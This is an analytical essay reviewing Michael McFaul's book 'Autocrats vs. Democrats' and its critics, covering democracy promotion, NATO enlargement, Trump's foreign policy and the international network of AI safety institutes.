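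Democracy promotion is the most contested part of the plan. McFaul means peaceful support for democratic movements and institutions. His models are the US Agency for International Development (USAID), founded by John F. Kennedy, the National Endowment for Democracy, created during Reagan's presidency, and broadcasters such as Voice of America. He wants to restore the aid and broadcasting that Trump cut, but also to get more of the money to activists, because intermediaries absorb too much of it. He would concentrate on fragile democracies, election monitoring, independent media, courts and exiled dissidents.

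In *Supporting Freedom Abroad Is Still in America's National Interests*, an October 2026 essay in Freedom Frequency, McFaul accepts that taxpayers are right to question programmes that support freedom abroad after two decades of global democratic decline. He suggests more modest goals, such as defending new democracies and teaching people about freedom. He also criticises Biden, who held three democracy summits but created nothing on the scale of USAID or the National Endowment for Democracy.

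McFaul cites polls to show that the public would support this. In a 2026 Gallup survey, 55 percent of Americans called promoting human rights abroad a "very important" goal, compared with 83 percent for preventing terrorism. In a Reagan Institute survey, 83 percent agreed that the country has a moral obligation to stand up for human rights and democracy "whenever possible". The phrase "whenever possible" makes it easy to agree, and neither result shows what people would give up for these goals.

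McFaul's best evidence that the programmes work is the contrast after 1989 between Eastern Europe, where Western aid and the prospect of joining NATO and the European Union helped new democracies survive, and Russia, where the West did much less. He says the next democratic opening in a major autocracy should be treated like 1945 rather than 1991. The comparison is suggestive, but Washington cannot offer reformers in Asia or Africa anything comparable to European Union membership. Eastern Europe and Russia also differed in ways that had nothing to do with aid.

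If Putin and Xi fear democratic movements above all, as McFaul argues, American money for those movements will make relations worse. McFaul can reply that restraint would gain little. He told an audience at UCLA that, to the best of his knowledge, the Obama administration had nothing to do with the fall of Egypt's Hosni Mubarak, an American ally, in 2011, yet Putin still blamed Washington. This is a reasonable defence of modest programmes, but not of a large campaign aimed at Russia or China, which could make such accusations true.

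McFaul puts domestic reforms before any of this. He wants stronger voting rights, tighter limits on presidential power and more spending on education and research. Clemens compares him with George Kennan, the diplomat who devised containment and also urged Americans to improve their own society. This part of the plan has the weakest Cold War precedent, since McFaul thinks polarisation is worse today than at any point in that period.

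### The network of AI safety institutes

AI is one of the few areas where McFaul names an existing project for the democracies to build on, the international network of AI safety institutes. These institutes are government bodies that test advanced AI models and study their risks. GZERO Media reported that the network formed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Its ten members were the United States, Canada, Britain, France, the European Union, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Kenya.

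The network first met in San Francisco that November. According to the Center for AI Policy's *CAIP Celebrates the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024), the delegates pledged $11 million for research on protection against fraud and nonconsensual deepfakes. They also jointly tested a model in several languages. A network is well suited to such tests because safeguards that work in English may fail in other languages.

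McFaul wants the "free world" to expand its joint work from there. His model is the burst of institution-building after World War II. He told his UCLA audience that democracies need closer institutional ties on AI and critical minerals, because China will build its own institutions whether or not they do. The San Francisco meeting was a very small start by that standard, since the institutes had only a research fund and a shared test, while the institutions of the 1940s had large budgets and, in NATO's case, a promise of mutual defence.

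Two months after the meeting, Trump returned to office. In June 2025 his administration renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which remains part of the Commerce Department. Britain had already replaced "Safety" with "Security" in the name of its institute. In December 2025 the network also dropped "Safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Kraus (2025), in *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*, sees a broader shift away from safety and notes that a statement on AI from that year's G7 summit in Canada does not contain the word.

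The network's new name describes a group that compares methods of measurement, and McFaul has something more ambitious in mind. Names and communiqués are weak evidence, though, since an institute can run the same tests under any title. Shared methods would help governments agree on whether a model is dangerous, but would not oblige any of them to act.

Washington's attitude matters more here than in most coalitions because American companies make the leading closed models. Other members can test only what those companies choose to show them, and only the American government has much power to demand more. Chinese open-weight models are easier to test because any institute can download them without asking Beijing.

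The network also fits awkwardly into a contest between autocrats and democrats. Singapore is a member, although one party has governed it since 1959. China is not, but Carnegie Endowment (2025) reports that in February 2025 China launched the China AI Safety and Development Association, which it describes as its counterpart to the institutes. Carnegie also reports that China has begun to discuss catastrophic risks more concretely. McFaul writes that some contact between American and Chinese researchers is best for AI research. The democracies could agree on tests among themselves and then compare results with the Chinese body. That would fit his wish to compete and cooperate at the same time, though it would make the network less exclusively democratic.

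### What the plan asks of Washington

Nearly everything in the plan depends on US willingness to lead. Congress would have to fund aid and broadcasting for decades. Presidents would have to consult allies before going to war, exempt them from broad tariffs and stay in international organisations even when these are frustrating. McFaul would fix such bodies rather than leave them, because China will stay and gain influence.

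At UCLA in spring 2026, McFaul gave Trump a C-plus, joking that this is a failing grade at Stanford. He gave some credit for higher military spending and a healthy economy, though he was unsure whether Trump deserved credit for the economy. He accused Trump of destroying US alliances through his designs on Greenland and Canada, and of demanding NATO's help in reopening the Strait of Hormuz after starting the war with Iran without consulting any ally except Israel. Trump had also withdrawn the United States from some 40 United Nations organisations and shut down much of its machinery for promoting democracy, although McFaul said that Congress was helping to restore it.

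The grade would presumably have been lower by October. Trump eased sanctions on Russian diesel and said that Ukraine needed a new president. McFaul saw no Russian concession in return and wrote that he could not think of "a bigger and more tragic reversal in US foreign policy". McFaul has opposed Trump for years and served a Democratic president, but these criticisms follow from the book's standards. Trump does not share those standards, and McFaul says that Trump divides the world into strong and weak leaders, not autocrats and democrats.

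In a June 2026 interview, McFaul said that "the autocratic international is tight" and that the democracies are "way more divided". The democracies' division is hard to dispute, but his claim about the autocrats goes further than his book, at least as Pedro Doria's wiki summarises it. In that summary, Russia and China have an entente but no formal alliance, Russia needs China more than China needs Russia, and Xi has avoided being drawn fully into Putin's war. Russia's military alliance also failed to defend Armenia, one of its members. The autocrats look united mainly in comparison with NATO today.

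Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, has drawn a different conclusion from the same troubles. He describes a rupture in the old order and wants middle powers to work together. McFaul agrees about the rupture but thinks Carney's response is bad for both the middle powers and the United States. He prefers to count on American renewal because Americans, unlike Russians and Chinese, can still correct their leaders' mistakes through free elections. But those elections also make it hard for allies to rely on the United States. Voters could again elect a president who values alliances in 2028 and vote that president out four years later, which is too short a time to plan a navy or an AI testing regime around.

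## What reviewers dispute

Reviewers' opinions of the book depend a good deal on their views of American foreign policy since 1991. The most favorable specialist review is by Walter Clemens, an emeritus professor of political science, who writes for CEPA that McFaul offers many reasons to trust in democracy's long-term strengths. Bolton, the founder of the news site Global Atlanta, recommends the book to readers of all political views. Publishers Weekly's reviewer found it "insightful and stimulating" but sometimes "tone-deaf".

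The harshest reviews come from writers who think Washington caused many of the troubles McFaul describes. In Reason's *A Nostalgic Read for Foreign Policy Elites*, Emma Ashford, a foreign policy scholar at the Stimson Center, argues that the book feels as if McFaul wrote it in 2015. In The Ideas Letter's *Cold War Fixations*, Lily Lynch, who co-founded Balkanist Magazine, finds it useful in places but "exasperating". The American Conservative's *Propaganda Reset* calls the book's argument "liberal imperialism". Servaes (2026), writing for the news agency IDN, is also critical but adds little, because he quotes Ashford and repeats much of her wording.

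Francis Fukuyama's praise for a "monumental account" is an endorsement of the kind publishers request to sell books, rather than a review, and Fukuyama is McFaul's colleague at Stanford. Reviews in major newspapers and scholarly journals are hard to find, though journals often take more than a year to publish them.

Reviewers most readily accept McFaul's measured view of China, which even Lynch finds convincing. The main dissent comes from The Spectator's *New world chaos, old-fashioned debate*, which argues that McFaul attacks a straw man when he denies that China is an existential threat. McFaul told his UCLA audience that he had heard a politician call China an existential threat on television the day before.

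The reviewers say very little about technology. Clemens, Ashford and Lynch each mention AI once, in passing, and none of them assesses McFaul's position on chip exports or discusses AI surveillance.

### Defining democracy and autocracy

Lynch complains that McFaul never defines democracy or autocracy. She thinks he stretches "autocracy" to cover whatever he dislikes and uses "democratic", "liberal" and "pro-Western" interchangeably. She sees the same looseness in the guest list for Biden's first Summit for Democracy in 2021, which included India under Narendra Modi, the Philippines under Rodrigo Duterte, Serbia under Aleksandar Vučić and Brazil under Jair Bolsonaro. The American Conservative's reviewer adds that Putin and Xi were elected too, Xi by the almost 3,000 members of the National People's Congress.

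McFaul could have dealt with much of this in one sentence by stating the usual test of a democracy, whether citizens can vote their rulers out. Russia and China fail it. The leaders whose invitations Lynch questions do better than she implies, since Bolsonaro lost in 2022 and McFaul reported the defeat of Vučić's party in October 2026. But the result is often clear only afterwards, so the test is little help to officials deciding whom to invite. Biden left out Hungary, for example, and in 2026 McFaul cited its election as proof that democracies can renew themselves.

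In practice, McFaul relies on Freedom House's scores, which treat freedom as a matter of degree. In *I'm a Progressive Internationalist, Not a 'Liberal Hawk'* (2026), he accepts that there are "varieties of democracies and autocracies". He told The Wire China that Putin's rule is highly personal, whereas regional and central leaders in China still bargain inside the party. Ashford and Lynch call his outlook Manichean, meaning that he divides the world into good and evil. That description fits the book's title better than it fits these statements. McFaul told PBS that the world's complexity was his main message. If so, the title was an odd choice, and colleagues in Beijing told him it was provocative.

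Lynch also thinks Moscow and Beijing may object to liberalism, meaning individual rights and limits on the state, rather than to democracy. She points out that the Russian and Chinese ambassadors published a joint defence of "people's democratic rights" before the 2021 summit. She credits McFaul with considering this idea but says he rejects it without a substantive rebuttal. One rebuttal is that the Russian protests that alarmed Putin in 2011 began with a call for honest elections, which is a democratic demand on any definition.

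The American Conservative's reviewer cites American alliances with autocracies such as Qatar, which hosts a major American air base and whose emir holds all executive and legislative authority. These alliances make it harder for Washington to present its foreign policy as a defence of democracy, but they do not refute McFaul's explanation of conflict, which allows for many autocracies to be harmless or helpful.

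The same reviewer goes too far in arguing that McFaul cares less about Russian democracy than about obedience to Washington. The reviewer cites a passage in which McFaul says he wondered whether Russia would consolidate democracy and "remain inside our tent". In an interview for the Hoover Institution, Peter Robinson quoted a longer version, which continues "or drift back toward its long tradition of autocratic governance". Both possibilities McFaul raises concern Russian democracy, which the shortened quotation obscures.

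Lynch's best evidence that the framework misleads McFaul is McFaul's account of Xi's 2024 visit to Serbia. McFaul attributes the visit to an affinity between two leaders who are both distant from Washington. Lynch points out that Xi came on the anniversary of NATO's 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, which McFaul does not mention. A shared grievance against NATO explains the timing better than a shared type of government does.

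Lynch also alleges two factual errors. McFaul writes that only Russian forces took part when the Collective Security Treaty Organization, Russia's military alliance, intervened in Kazakhstan in 2022. Lynch says Armenia sent a hundred soldiers. She is right that other members took part, since Belarus, Kyrgyzstan and Tajikistan also sent troops. The mistake makes the alliance look weaker than it was, though Lynch agrees with McFaul that it cannot compare with NATO. Her second allegation is less certain. McFaul writes that "Russian officers" helped Serbia's government repress protesters in 2023. Lynch calls this speculation but allows that it might be true.

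### NATO, Serbia and the break with Russia

Ashford says the book is "entirely silent" on NATO expansion and its part in Europe's present tensions. The excerpt in Literary Hub is consistent with this. In it, McFaul lists American actions that damaged the international order, including the bombing of Serbia and the invasion of Iraq, but not NATO expansion. One excerpt cannot establish what a book of more than 500 pages leaves out. But if Ashford is right, the omission is serious, because NATO expansion is the main alternative to McFaul's explanation of the war in Ukraine.

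McFaul has addressed NATO enlargement in interviews. Robinson raised the historian Mary Sarotte's argument that the way Washington enlarged NATO lost it options with Russia and a chance of lasting cooperation. McFaul said he "radically" disagreed. He conceded that enlargement was "a variable" and not always a neutral one, but said it was often a non-issue. Putin himself talked early on about joining NATO. McFaul told Kim that when George W. Bush announced a massive expansion in 2002, "it was not a big deal". At a 2010 NATO summit in Lisbon, which McFaul attended, Russia's president, Dmitry Medvedev, said the animosity was over.

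This record counts against the idea that NATO enlargement made conflict inevitable. It is a weaker argument against Sarotte, who objects to how NATO grew. McFaul thinks the biggest American mistake was failing to do more for Russia in the 1990s. This is close to Sarotte's view, although she blames the handling of the alliance rather than a lack of help.

McFaul's chronology should also include April 2008, when NATO declared that Ukraine and Georgia would one day become members. Russia invaded Georgia that August. The thaw of 2010 shows that relations could recover even after this. When Russia first invaded Ukraine in 2014, Ukraine was officially non-aligned and had no prospect of joining NATO soon. The immediate trigger, as McFaul says, was the fall of Ukraine's president.

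The two explanations are hard to separate, because a Ukraine that chooses its own governments can also choose its alliances. Finland joined NATO in 2023 without a Russian invasion, which suggests that a NATO border alone does not start a war, though most of Russia's army was deployed in Ukraine at the time. Finland had also been a democracy next door to Russia for generations, so democracy alone does not start one either. McFaul's theory therefore needs his further claim that Putin regards Ukrainians as Russians. With that claim, the war looks at least as much like an imperial project as a reaction to democracy, and McFaul comes close to saying so when he tells Robinson that Putin is driven by "his imperial ideas".

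The 1999 bombing of Serbia raises a similar dispute. McFaul writes in the book that it "did not permanently alter US-Russia bilateral relations". Lynch counters by quoting an article McFaul published in 1999, in which he said that the bombing had opened a new era in those relations and warned of a dramatic turn for the worse if militant anti-Western forces came to power. She argues that American actions can do damage that becomes apparent only years later.

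McFaul's later judgement fits the years immediately afterwards better, since Bush and Putin cooperated closely in 2001 and 2002. But the grievance lasted, and Putin brought up the bombing of Belgrade in his 2022 speech announcing the invasion of Ukraine. He may have been looking for excuses, but the United States had given him a good one by acting without UN Security Council approval. McFaul accepts in the Literary Hub excerpt that this damaged America's reputation.

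Ashford argues more broadly that the book lets the foreign policy elite "escape any complicity" in today's problems. She says it gives Iraq only a few paragraphs, and asks whether Europe's nationalist parties would have come so close to power without the intervention in Libya. McFaul told his UCLA audience that he had given American failures a whole chapter. He writes that he supported the Libyan intervention as a White House official and that it left a collapsed state, partly because of a lack of planning. In his November 2026 essay, he says he did not support the decision to invade Iraq but wishes he had opposed it more strongly.

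So the phrase "any complicity" is unfair. But in the Literary Hub excerpt, McFaul describes the harm from these wars mostly as lost reputation and lost enthusiasm for later interventions, while Ashford asks whether the wars helped produce the nationalism he now wants to defeat. He came closer to her view in the Hoover interview, where he said that foreign policy elites in both parties had believed the American people's views didn't matter, and that this led to "some really bad policies".

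### Trump as an isolationist

Lynch counts 27 uses of "isolationism" and 21 of "isolationist" in McFaul's book, mostly about Trump. She prefers the political scientist Barry Posen's terms, "aggressive unilateralism" and "illiberal hegemony", and says people in Iran and Venezuela would not think America had withdrawn from world affairs. The Spectator's reviewer says the label "will not quite do", citing the air strikes on Iran in June 2025, the campaign against drug cartels in the Caribbean and Trump's attempts to mediate in several conflicts.

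McFaul answered at UCLA in 2026 that Trump is both an isolationist and a unilateralist, and that choosing one label is a mistake. He had already paired the two words in the book. His evidence for isolationism was Trump's withdrawal from international organisations.

McFaul's own definitions support his critics' case. He told Kim that Americans have long had two separate debates, one about whether to engage with the world and another about whether to do so alone or through institutions. Leaving a UN body belongs to the second debate, so it is evidence of unilateralism rather than isolationism. He also told Kim that Trump was an isolationist "when it comes to the use of power", but the war with Iran has made that very hard to defend. Cuts to foreign aid and threats to withdraw troops from Europe are better evidence for the isolationist label, but they amount to a retreat from particular commitments.

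"Isolationist" describes part of the public better than it describes the president. Lynch quotes a 2023 poll from the book in which 40 percent of Americans favoured isolationism and 17 percent favoured engagement. An argument for staying engaged is a reasonable answer to people who favour isolationism. Answering a president who goes to war without consulting Congress or most allies requires an argument about restraint and consent, which McFaul made when he criticised the Iran war.

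McFaul admits in *Reflections on Writing Autocrats vs. Democrats* that he often felt he was working with incomplete information because Trump changes his positions so frequently.

### Autocrats at home

McFaul writes that the greatest threats to America now come from within. Lynch thinks this legitimises "a beefed-up McCarthyism", because if autocrats abroad justify exceptional measures, the supposed autocrats at home might too. She accuses him of treating tens of millions of Americans as a fifth column. Ashford asks whether lumping Trump and his voters with foreign autocrats is the best way to rebuild confidence in democracy.

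McFaul's comparison is mainly about how leaders use power. Keen On America's *A former US ambassador to Russia warns of America's slide into autocracy*, in summarising his argument, describes how Putin used the law against his enemies and reorganised property rights to silence independent media. People can check whether an American president is doing the same without judging anyone's vote. Lynch concedes that it is "a bit unclear" whether McFaul includes Trump's voters in the comparison, and he told Robinson that "we can't keep calling fellow Americans enemies". McFaul proposes easier voting and tighter limits on presidents, whereas McCarthyism punished people for their opinions.

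Ashford has a better argument about those presidents. McFaul's strategy calls for more military power and more activity abroad, and whoever wins the next election will inherit both. The limits he proposes on presidential power would therefore have to be enacted first, and a president of either party would have little reason to sign them.

McFaul could hardly exempt the United States from his theory about regime type, but including it creates a difficulty that the reviewers miss. He says the country still holds free and fair elections and yet is threatening other democracies. If he is right about the elections, a democracy can threaten its democratic allies, and regime type explains less than he claims. He could attribute the threats to the character of the individual leader, his third cause of conflict, but then democratic institutions provide less protection than the book's title implies.

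### Selling the programme to voters

Several reviewers doubt that Americans would accept McFaul's proposals. He wants to encourage companies to invest more abroad to counter Chinese investment, a plan that Publishers Weekly's reviewer expects to be unpopular with "cash-strapped American voters". The reviewer for India's World finds that plan and trade blocs restricted to democracies "politically unrealistic". Ashford thinks the whole vision would be hard to achieve and wonders how a club of democracies would regard the United States.

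Servaes calls McFaul vague about concrete plans. That criticism is harder to sustain. Ukraine Insights' *Review of "Autocrats vs. Democrats"* praises his "specific, actionable proposals", and the Publishers Weekly review mentions his proposals for anti-ship missiles for Taiwan and a national holiday for elections. McFaul also described to Kim an "International Platform for Freedom", a sort of eBay connecting democrats around the world. However, he doesn't rank his proposals by priority. An election holiday would cost little and needs no foreign partner, while a new trade bloc would take years to negotiate and could collapse after one election.

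The Spectator's reviewer is gloomier, and thinks McFaul's audience has "long since left" for the ideological barricades. McFaul has tried to reach that audience. He told Robinson that internationalists have to win the argument in places like Bozeman, Montana, and Boise, Idaho, and by October 2026 he had given 50 talks in 17 states. He says the audiences were terrific, but people who attend a talk on foreign policy are probably not the ones he most needs to persuade. He would also need votes in Congress to pass his reforms, and the polarisation he hopes to reduce makes those votes harder to get.
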